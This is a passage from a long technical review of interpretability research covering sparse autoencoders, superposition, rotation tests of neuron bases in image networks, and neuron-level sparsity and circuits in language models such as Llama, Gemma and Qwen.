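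When a lamp and a wheel appear together, though, an encoder that uses the three concept directions gives (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). A more powerful algorithm could find the correct answer by searching for the smallest nonnegative code that rebuilds the vector exactly. Bricken and colleagues avoided such algorithms, partly because they might recover features that the model can't access. An SAE's encoder is similar to an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as able as the model to recover features.

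They applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They judged the resulting features easier to interpret than the neurons.

### What a rotation does to an SAE

Suppose we rotate the layer, so that every activation vector h becomes Qh. We can replace E with EQᵀ, D with QD and b with Qb, and leave c alone. The new code is

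ReLU(EQᵀ(Qh − Qb) + c) = ReLU(E(h − b) + c) = f

which is the same as before. The reconstruction becomes Qĥ, and its error is ‖Qh − Qĥ‖² = ‖h − ĥ‖², because a rotation preserves lengths. The columns of QD also still have length 1. Every possible SAE for the original layer therefore has a counterpart for the rotated layer with the same codes and the same loss. The best codes for one are also the best for the other, so the SAE objective has no preference for the neuron axes.

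This fails for a general invertible matrix M. Replacing E with EM⁻¹, D with MD and b with Mb still gives the same codes, but the error becomes ‖M(h − ĥ)‖², which weights some errors more than others. The columns of MD may also no longer have length 1.

For example, suppose lamps have an axis to themselves and a lamp's value on it is 1. If λ is 1, the best code for the lamp is f = ½, which minimizes (1 − f)² + f. If M shrinks that axis to a tenth of its length, the quantity to minimize becomes (0.1 − f)² + f, and the best code is f = 0. The best SAE therefore doesn't encode lamps, although a linear decoder could still detect them perfectly. Whitening the activations first would avoid this, because whitened versions of the two layers differ only by a rotation.

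Even for a rotation, the two SAEs may learn different features in practice, because Adam, the optimizer Bricken and colleagues used, takes steps that depend on the coordinates.

### Does an SAE find the network's own units?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies of the models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens really activated the feature. In many cases, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared.

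A random network has learned nothing, so a readable feature is not enough to show that an SAE has found part of a learned computation. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. One explanation Heap and colleagues suggest is that text is already made up of sparse parts, such as individual words, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. The SAE would then be describing the random network correctly, and the problem would be that the score doesn't measure abstractness.

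*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) raises a different problem. If SAEs of different sizes find different units, it is unclear which are the network's own. The L1 penalty, which favors codes with a smaller sum, can cause this. Suppose a layer represents a terrier as 3 parts "dog" plus 1 part "terrier", at right angles, and a poodle as 3 parts "dog" plus 1 part "poodle". With separate units for the two parts, the code for a terrier adds up to 4. With a single unit that points directly at the terrier's vector, the sum is √10, or about 3.2. An SAE with enough units will therefore learn one per breed and none for "dog", even if the next layer reads the "dog" direction. An SAE with only one unit will learn a direction close to "dog".

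A defender can reply that "dog" and "terrier" are both real concepts at different levels of detail. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is really composed of features, but they found evidence that different models have similar features, which they take as a sign that features are more than a convenient description. Still, if the dictionary's size determines which concepts get a unit, sparsity alone can't identify the right units. Researchers also have to test which directions the later layers use.

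SAEs can also fail because of poor tuning. Oskin trained one with 256 units and chose the L1 penalty by hand. More than 200 of the units were active at once, and Oskin describes the result as a dense rotation rather than a real dictionary. When the penalty is too weak, training optimizes only for reconstruction, which any directions that span the data can achieve. The usual remedy is to keep only the k largest entries of the code and set the others to zero, as Heap and colleagues did with k = 32. Oskin found that a working SAE recovers features that a person can name, but prefers to read the model's own weights because an SAE is a second model that researchers have to understand.

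Even if a search finds the right units, the connections between them may not be readable. In the 120-degree example, a later neuron that reads the lamp direction also receives −½ from every wheel, even if wheels are irrelevant to what it computes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. A large interference weight can make two features look like part of the same circuit even if they never occur together.

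### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

This matters less if superposition is rare. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for it. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network with a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

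Another apparent example was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car signal across those neurons for later layers to recover, much as a later neuron recovers the lamp signal in the 120-degree example. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination." Without a later neuron that recovers the signal, the circuit isn't evidence of storage. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

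InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed full of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, along with weak tools that made the layer look worse than it was. After changes to the architecture, but not to the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the smallest versions should have combined unrelated concepts. Instead, they represented broader concepts, with a single car neuron replacing several for different kinds of car.

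Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows in small steps during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron had two unrelated roles.

The retrained image networks are the strongest evidence in this case because they directly test a prediction of the superposition hypothesis. But they classify images, and a language model may need many more concepts relative to its size. For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit, which estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers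 understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

The answer may also differ between parts of the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP hidden layers. One reason is that the stream must compress much more. In a model with 32 blocks, each with a hidden layer four times as wide as the stream, 128 neurons write to the stream for each of its coordinates. Another is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points to results from a method that splits a model's weights into separate parts, in which the MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons. If this is right, researchers have to search for directions in the residual stream but may not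 need to in the MLP layers.

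## Does rotating an image network make its units harder to interpret?

If the neuron axes are arbitrary, randomly rotating a layer should leave its units about as easy to interpret as before. Image networks suit this test because people can mark exactly where a concept appears in a picture, so researchers can score a unit without relying on their own impressions.

### The 2017 test

Bau and colleagues compared two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer match some interpretable concept, so a rotation would change which concepts the units detect but not how many. The second is that training finds a special basis that aligns concepts with individual units, so a rotation would reduce the number of concepts the units detect. They treated the first hypothesis as the default because Szegedy and colleagues had found that random directions were as meaningful as units.

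The labeled image set covers 1,197 concepts, from colors to whole scenes. To score a unit against a concept, take the regions where the unit's value is in its top 0.5% and divide their overlap with the concept's regions by the combined area of both. The unit counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. Suppose lamps cover 1% of all positions. If a unit's top 0.5% lies entirely on lamps, the overlap is 0.5% and the combined area is 1%, so the score is 0.5. If only a tenth of those top positions lie on lamps, the overlap is 0.05% and the combined area is 1.45%, so the score is about 0.034, just below the cutoff.

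Bau and colleagues scored a layer by counting the distinct concepts that its units detect, so ten units that all detect lamps add only one to the score.

They applied the test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. They then applied a uniformly random rotation to the layer's output and scored the 256 new coordinates in the same way. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%.

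The experiment also included partial rotations. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, and a partial rotation makes each turn through the same fraction of its full angle. The number of detected concepts fell as this fraction rose.

The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and dropped further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

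In the same work, the researchers tested whether a network can learn from rotated features. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the later layers, with and without a random rotation between the two. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The later layers could undo this rotation because it came after the ReLU, unlike the more damaging rotation in the retraining test described earlier.

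### Why random directions had looked as good

This result contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that units are no more meaningful than random directions, but not their observation that the top images for a random direction have something in common, because those images show only the extreme end of the direction's range. A score based on the top 0.5% of positions covers far more, for example 5,000 positions in a collection of 10,000 images with 100 positions each.

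The follow-up compares the best single unit with the best linear combination of units for each of five concepts. For most of the concepts, the single unit had a higher overlap score and more consistent top images. The head detector mentioned earlier was an exception.

"Best" here means the best of the randomly rotated coordinates. The researchers didn't search for the best possible combination of units. A full search could never do worse than the best unit, because a unit is itself a combination with only one nonzero weight. The comparison is therefore evidence against random directions, but not against the third view.

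### The same test without a ReLU

If the nonlinearity makes neurons special, rotation should matter only where there is one. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* tested this in 2022 on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The first was a ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to its input and applies ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no nonlinearity at that point.

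The researchers rotated the block outputs by increasing amounts and measured the share of units that detected some concept. The share fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed about the same in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in the ConvNeXt. It also rose in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50.

The modified ResNet-50 is the cleaner comparison, because a ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many other ways. With the ReLU removed, the modified network still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

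However, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer detectors even before rotation. If a layer's units are already no better than random directions, a rotation can't make them much worse. A detector count that barely changes could therefore mean either that the layer represents concepts in directions unrelated to the neuron axes, or that few of its directions match the labeled concepts at all.

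The second view predicts both the low starting count and the flat line, because training is less likely to align concepts with neurons when there is no ReLU. Researchers could test the two explanations by searching the modified network for its most interpretable directions. If they found about as many directions that detect concepts as the ordinary network has neurons that do, the ReLU would have affected only which directions the concepts lie along. If they found few, it would have affected which concepts the layer represents separately.

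The low starting count doesn't explain why the share rose in the ConvNeXt. A few directions with very large values may dominate the layer. A rotation would spread them across every coordinate, and many of the new units might then detect the same few concepts. This would raise the share of units that detect something without revealing more concepts, so Bau and colleagues' count of distinct concepts is a useful check.

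Part of the difference between the networks may come from the scoring. Network Dissection uses only a unit's highest values. That suits a ReLU unit, which is never negative, but a unit without a ReLU could also represent a concept with strongly negative values, which the method would miss.

Rotated coordinates can be negative too, so the original AlexNet test also ignored half of their range. But this can't fully explain the result. Reversing the sign of every coordinate of a random rotation gives another equally likely rotation, so on average the lowest values should match as many concepts as the highest. Counting both would therefore at most double the rotated layer's average count, from 20% of the unrotated layer's count to 40%.

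A ReLU doesn't guarantee readable units either. In the follow-up to Network Dissection, AlexNet had significantly fewer detectors when trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values, although its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. The paper suggests that normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. ReLU allows the same symmetries in both versions, so the nonlinearity can't alone determine how well concepts line up with neurons.

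### Neurons against principal components

Neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than directions that researchers choose carefully. Suppose a concept's direction in a layer of 256 units lies 25 degrees from one neuron's axis. The dot product of their unit vectors is about 0.9, while the dot product of the concept's direction with a random one typically has a magnitude of about 1/16, or 0.06. The neuron tracks the concept far better than the random direction does, but not as well as the concept's own direction.

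The more recent studies compare neurons with chosen directions. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used AlexNet's principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most.

To show people what an axis represents, Dey and colleagues chose points along it between its lowest and highest values. For each point, they found the image patches whose activation vectors were closest, which gave a row of patches running from one end of the axis to the other. They showed 22 participants two versions of the row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants were more accurate with principal components than with neurons in every layer. The gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected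 layers.

Dey and colleagues built each row from the patches whose activation vectors were nearest to points along an axis, which probably favors principal components. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the distance from a point on one neuron's axis to an activation vector depends mostly on the other 4,095 values, so the nearest patches may barely change along the row even if the neuron has a clear role. A leading principal component accounts for much more of the variation, so moving along it changes the nearest patches more. Dey and colleagues preferred this method because choosing the patches with the highest values makes it harder to isolate the effect of one axis.

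They also measured activations before the nonlinearity, so differences between negative values, which ReLU discards, contributed to the principal components. Supporters of the second view would want the comparison repeated on the values the next layer receives.

Two further tests measured completeness, or how much of the layer a given number of axes accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, it takes 42 principal components to account for 80% of the variance, or 2,782 neurons. Neurons could not have done better than principal components on this test, because by definition no other set of 42 directions accounts for more variance. If the variance were spread equally over the layer's 4,096 neurons, 80% of it would take 3,277 of them, so the high number for neurons mainly shows that no small group of them accounts for most of the variance.

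The second test removed axes one after another, starting with those of highest variance. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy faster than removing the same number of neurons. This is good evidence that the network uses the leading components. But each of these components carries more of the activation vector than a neuron does, so removing them took out more of the vector than removing the same number of neurons.

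It is also unclear how readable principal components are in the ordinary sense. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls their lack of interpretability a major bottleneck, since they maximize variance rather than meaning. The two positions are compatible, because a person could easily order patches that change gradually from smooth to busy without being able to name an object or part that the component detects.

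### Neurons against a learned dictionary

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of what people can recognize. Its three experiments covered 80 neurons from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, an older convolutional network. The researchers recruited 481 participants and analyzed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks.

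Colin and colleagues learned a matching direction for each neuron. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and collected the whole layer's activations on them. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Neither the weights nor the directions can have negative values, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. They learned ten directions for each neuron and kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

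In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Each participant was tested on only neurons or only learned directions. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The first experiment was flawed because participants could answer correctly without noticing what the unit detects. For example, if the nine activating images all show fish and the other nine all show monkeys, participants can just match the animal. In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore picked contrasting images from the same or related categories.

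| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.5 percentage points around each average. If we assume that participants either recognized the pattern or guessed, the ResNet50 scores of 76.2% and 85.1% correct mean that they recognized it in about 52% and 70% of trials, a substantial advantage. The advantage was smaller in VGG16, where the same calculation gives 54% and 63%.

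Learned directions also became easier to recognize in deeper layers, with a correlation between depth and recognizability of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after a correction for multiple tests. By a gradient-based estimate, the learned directions affected the networks' outputs about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

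ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 with learned directions, but the two networks did not differ significantly with neurons. Colin and colleagues connect this to how closely the directions line up with neurons, using a score that is 1 for a direction along a single neuron's axis and 0 for one spread evenly over the whole layer. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45.

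They interpret the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50, though the published abstract says only "potentially more superposed". A layer with fewer concepts than neurons would also get a low score if its concepts lay along rotated axes, so a low score could come from either superposition or a simple change of basis.

The study shows that a search can find directions that improve on neurons, but the comparison favored the learned directions. For each neuron, the method fitted ten directions to that neuron's own top images and then picked the one that was most often dominant, whereas the neuron was fixed. The researchers also didn't learn a dictionary for the whole layer's activations, which someone trying to explain the layer would need. They tested no random rotations, so their results can't be compared directly with the 80% drop in AlexNet.

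### Concepts without labels

Network Dissection can find only the concepts in its label set. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) identifies this limitation in concept-based methods generally, and Bau and colleagues acknowledged it in Network Dissection. Their own tests show its effect in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, where people could interpret 57 of 96 units. Raters found only 37% of the automatic labels for those units descriptive, compared with 82% of labels written by humans. The label set had too few words for simple colors and textures.

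Missing labels are unlikely to explain the effect of rotation. They let some detectors go unnoticed in both bases, and there is no reason to expect a random rotation to line up better with unlabeled concepts than with labeled ones. Missing labels are a bigger problem for chosen directions, which might systematically capture things nobody thought to label, such as a gradual change in viewing angle.

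Very common concepts can also go undetected. If a concept covers 20% of the positions, a unit whose top 0.5% of activations all fall on it scores only 0.5/20, or 0.025. That is too low to count as a detector, even if the unit never fires on anything else.

### Thresholds and top images

Bau and colleagues report that other overlap cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The effect of the activation threshold is harder to dismiss, because *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that a different threshold changes a neuron's explanation, and that low and high activations are associated with different categories of explanation.

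A top-0.5% threshold also suits some units better than others. For a sparse neuron that fires at 0.5% of positions, the threshold separates on from off. A rotated coordinate with a nearly Gaussian distribution has no separate on and off states, so the threshold falls at an arbitrary point, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Supporters of neuron-level explanations can reasonably reply that a clear difference between on and off is part of what makes a unit easy to interpret.

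Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several other measures of selectivity on a large set of AlexNet units and found that they gave divergent estimates. Whether a unit counts as an object detector therefore depends partly on the measure.

The results of all these studies of people's understanding also depend on which part of a unit's range they show. Colin and colleagues drew a neuron's activating images from its top 150 in the ImageNet validation set, so their task, like Szegedy and colleagues' comparison, doesn't show what happens at ordinary values. Those values matter because, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly across all inputs rather than concentrated in the few that activate it most.

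Being able to recognize a unit's pattern also doesn't mean being able to predict what the unit will do. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants judged which of two patches, placed over different parts of an image, would change a unit's value more. They were right 60% of the time when they had seen no examples of what activated the unit, only 66% or 67% when they had seen real images that activated it, and 68% when they had seen synthetic images designed to activate it as strongly as possible.

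## Are language models sparse in their neurons, and only there?

Bau and colleagues' test on AlexNet was informative because it compared a layer's neurons with a rotated copy of the same layer. Recent work on language models has focused instead on how few neurons are enough to reproduce what a model does.

Suppose 200 neurons reproduce some behavior. If a randomly rotated version of the model needs 20,000 coordinates to do the same, the behavior is unusually sparse in the neuron basis. If it needs only 250, the behavior is easy to reproduce in either basis, perhaps because the attention layers produce most of it. We therefore can't tell from the neuron count alone whether the neuron basis matters.

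### Finding the neurons behind one behavior

Arora and colleagues chose subject-verb agreement for their main test because it can be measured with a single number. Given "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B assigns a score to "are" and a score to "is", and the difference measures how much more likely the model makes the plural verb than the singular. They used four sentence templates, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the choice on another 40.

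A good circuit must be both faithful and complete. To measure faithfulness, the researchers keep the circuit's neurons and set all the others to their average values. They rescale the resulting score difference so that the intact model gets 1 and the model with every neuron averaged gets 0. If the intact model's difference is 4 and the fully averaged model's is 1, a circuit with a difference of 3.7 has a faithfulness of 0.9. To measure completeness, they set the circuit's neurons to their averages and keep the rest. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this test, which detects circuits that can perform the task but omit other neurons that also perform it.

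There are too many possible sets of neurons to test them all, so the researchers rank individual neurons by estimated effect. The estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's value between the two sentences by the gradient, which is how much the score difference changes per unit of the neuron's value. A neuron that goes from 1 to 5 with a gradient of 0.1 gets an estimate of 0.4. The gradient can change between those two values, so the researchers use a standard method, Integrated Gradients, to average it over several points, which took ten backward passes here.

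Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, a method that needs only one pass. RelP simplifies the model around a given input by holding some parts constant, including the attention weights and the number that normalization divides by. In a SwiGLU neuron, SiLU multiplies the gate by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor constant too. The neuron's value is then a constant times the gate times "up". Raising the neuron's whole input by 1% raises both the gate and "up" by 1%, so the value rises by about 2%. An ordinary gradient would therefore attribute twice the neuron's value to the input, and RelP halves the gradient to correct this. These simplifications affect only the ranking of neurons, because Arora and colleagues test the chosen neurons in the original model.

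With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed the gap by finding the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which scored nearly perfectly on both tests. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

### Neurons against other coordinates

The study's closest equivalent to a change of basis is its comparison of neuron values with MLP outputs. An MLP output is the vector the block adds to the residual stream after the down-projection, so its coordinates are those of the stream. Circuits built from these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neuron values. Earlier studies had used MLP outputs as the baseline for comparing SAEs with "neurons", which made neurons look much less sparse than they are.

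The size of the gap makes sense because a single active neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, and that vector generally has a nonzero entry at every coordinate. A circuit may therefore need thousands of output coordinates to reproduce the contribution of one neuron. Arora and colleagues suggest that neuron values work better than output coordinates because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis.

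But MLP outputs are not a rotated copy of the neurons, because they have fewer coordinates than the hidden layer, so the down-projection isn't invertible and loses some information about the neurons. The outliers that appear when models train with Adam show that the stream's axes aren't random either. Depth may also matter, since the highest-ranked output coordinates cluster in the last two layers, while the highest-ranked neurons are spread more evenly through the model.

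A cleaner control would rotate the neuron values in each layer, rank the rotated coordinates in the same way, and set the low-ranked ones to their averages. In the earlier four-neuron example, if only the lamp neuron changes, by 2, and its gradient is 1 while the others are 0, the four estimates are (2, 0, 0, 0). After the Hadamard rotation, the changes are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the gradients are (½, ½, ½, ½), so each estimate is ½. The total is still 2, because a rotation preserves dot products, but a circuit now needs all four units to account for it. Arora and colleagues' results give good reason to expect the same in Llama, but they don't include this control, so the size of the effect is unknown.

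The comparison with SAEs bears on the third view because SAEs are used to search for better units than the neurons. For this behavior, they improved very little on the neurons. Arora and colleagues found much the same in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, raising the number of SAE features from about 16,000 to 65,000 made no significant difference. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, an error that neurons don't have, and the researchers let this error count as an extra unit in a circuit. But agreement is one of the simplest things a language model does, and SAEs might help more with behaviors that depend on subtler concepts.

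A small set of neurons can also have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers ranked up to 500,000 connections per example and needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping neurons that do similar things.

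### From Dallas to Austin

Their second case gives an example of such groups. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An earlier study traced these steps in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that stand in for the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

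Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 of these by hand, all with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's values by a number between −4 and 4 to see how the answer changed. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer, generally in the way their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The group labeled "state" never changed the top answer.

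Changing the value of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This worked for most of the 50 questions of this kind.

This is strong evidence that particular neurons have particular roles in the computation, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers used the descriptions to select fewer than a tenth of the neurons. The descriptions can also mislead in either direction. For example, a layer 17 neuron in one of the agreement circuits fires on plural nouns in several languages, according to the researchers' reading of its top examples, but the automatic description of its positive values includes "words indicating qualities or categories".

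### Removing 92% of the neurons

A circuit explains one behavior at a time, whereas Tigges and colleagues ran a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that covers everything the model predicts. For each token and layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts. Removing the other 92.2% raised the loss by 2.9%.

The study's abstract gives no matching figure for a rotated basis, but we can work out how much of an activation vector would survive the same treatment there. After a dense rotation, the coordinates of a sparse layer are close to Gaussian, as the kurtosis calculation showed. Scale them to have a variance of 1, and suppose we keep every coordinate whose absolute value is above some threshold t. Write φ(x) for the height of the Gaussian curve at x and Φ(t) for the probability that a value falls below t. The share of coordinates we keep is

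2(1 − Φ(t))

and this equals 7.8% when t is about 1.76. The share of the squared length we keep is

2 ∫ x²φ(x) dx, from t to infinity

The derivative of xφ(x) is φ(x) − x²φ(x), so the integral works out to tφ(t) + 1 − Φ(t). The share is therefore

2tφ(t) + 2(1 − Φ(t)) ≈ 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38

In a fully mixed basis, the strongest 7.8% of the coordinates hold about 38% of the squared length. This is nearly five times their share of the coordinates, because we chose the largest ones. At the other extreme, in the model layer with about 41 of 4,096 neurons active, the strongest 320 neurons (also 7.8%) would almost always hold all of the squared length.

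The 38% measures size and can't be converted into a loss. A neuron with a large value but a short output vector adds a lot to the squared length and very little to the residual stream. Later layers may also ignore some errors and amplify others. A model missing 62% of the squared length in every layer would probably do much worse than one whose loss rose by 2.9%, but only an experiment could show how much worse.

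A simple experiment would multiply the neuron values at each layer by a random rotation, keep the largest 7.8% of the results, multiply by the inverse rotation and let the model continue. In a model with experts, each expert would need its own rotation, because different tokens go to different experts. If the loss rose far more than 2.9%, the sparsity would be specific to the neuron basis. The neuron basis may not do better on every such test, since a rotation makes four-bit rounding more accurate. Rounding works best when all the values have a similar size, whereas removing the weakest values works best when their sizes differ.

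### Larger models use a smaller share but more neurons

The 7.8% figure covers only neurons in the experts that the model chooses for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. In a reply to their study, inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, which raised the fraction kept to about 18%. (The two percentages imply that the shared expert has about 500 neurons in each layer.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be removed, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

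Most of the 23 models in the reply are dense, meaning they have no experts and every neuron processes every token. The Gemma 3 pattern, in which larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total, appears in all four dense families.

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
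| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, while the share kept falls by less than half. Explaining everything the largest model does for one token would therefore mean accounting for 286,000 neuron values. This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 200 neurons, since predicting ordinary text well takes far more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are". But a falling share doesn't guarantee that larger models will be easier to understand.

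The Gaussian calculation shows another reason for caution about dense models. The more coordinates we keep, the better a fully mixed basis does:

| Share of coordinates kept | Model that needs this share | Squared length that a fully mixed basis would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, chosen experts only | 38% |
| 12% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the shared expert | 49% |
| 21.5% | Largest Gemma 3 | 67% |
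| 37.9% | Smallest Gemma 3 | 86% |

For the smallest Gemma 3 model, a basis whose coordinates have no meaning could keep 86% of the squared length. The model's neurons may keep more, but the share of neurons it needs is weak evidence that they are special.

Neurons in experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. But a neuron can fire only on the tokens that its expert receives. If a model sends mostly programming code to one expert, a neuron there will seem to specialize in code even if it would fire just as strongly on poetry. To test this, inneratom-ai took two models with experts and grouped the same tokens by similarity, using k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the model's own router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, which suggests that much of their selectivity came from the sorting.

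A defender of neurons can reply that the router is part of the model, so a neuron that only receives code is a code neuron in practice. The finding may also not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing, and inneratom-ai had not yet run the test on it.

### Does each neuron have one job?

Sparsity alone doesn't make neurons readable, so supporters of neuron-level explanations also need evidence about what individual neurons do, such as Cammarata's work on Qwen3-32B. It treats each neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

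Results from 2023 were far worse. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron have all changed since, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

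Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the figure look more favorable. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that about 81% of neurons have one main job at each end, and those two jobs could be unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges how much the number depends on such choices. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations also cover other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one job or several depends on the activation threshold and on how broadly a researcher defines a job. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from small samples.

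Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's job by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group these patterns into "modes". Two texts that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

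They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's high activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron caused, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
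- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from the least demanding of these tests. If a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado, even a vague description such as "American places" would usually distinguish its texts from random ones. The contrast is too easy, as it was in Colin and colleagues' first experiment on image networks, and texts about Utah or Wyoming would make a harder test. The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because it requires the right values at the right tokens and measures their effect on the model.

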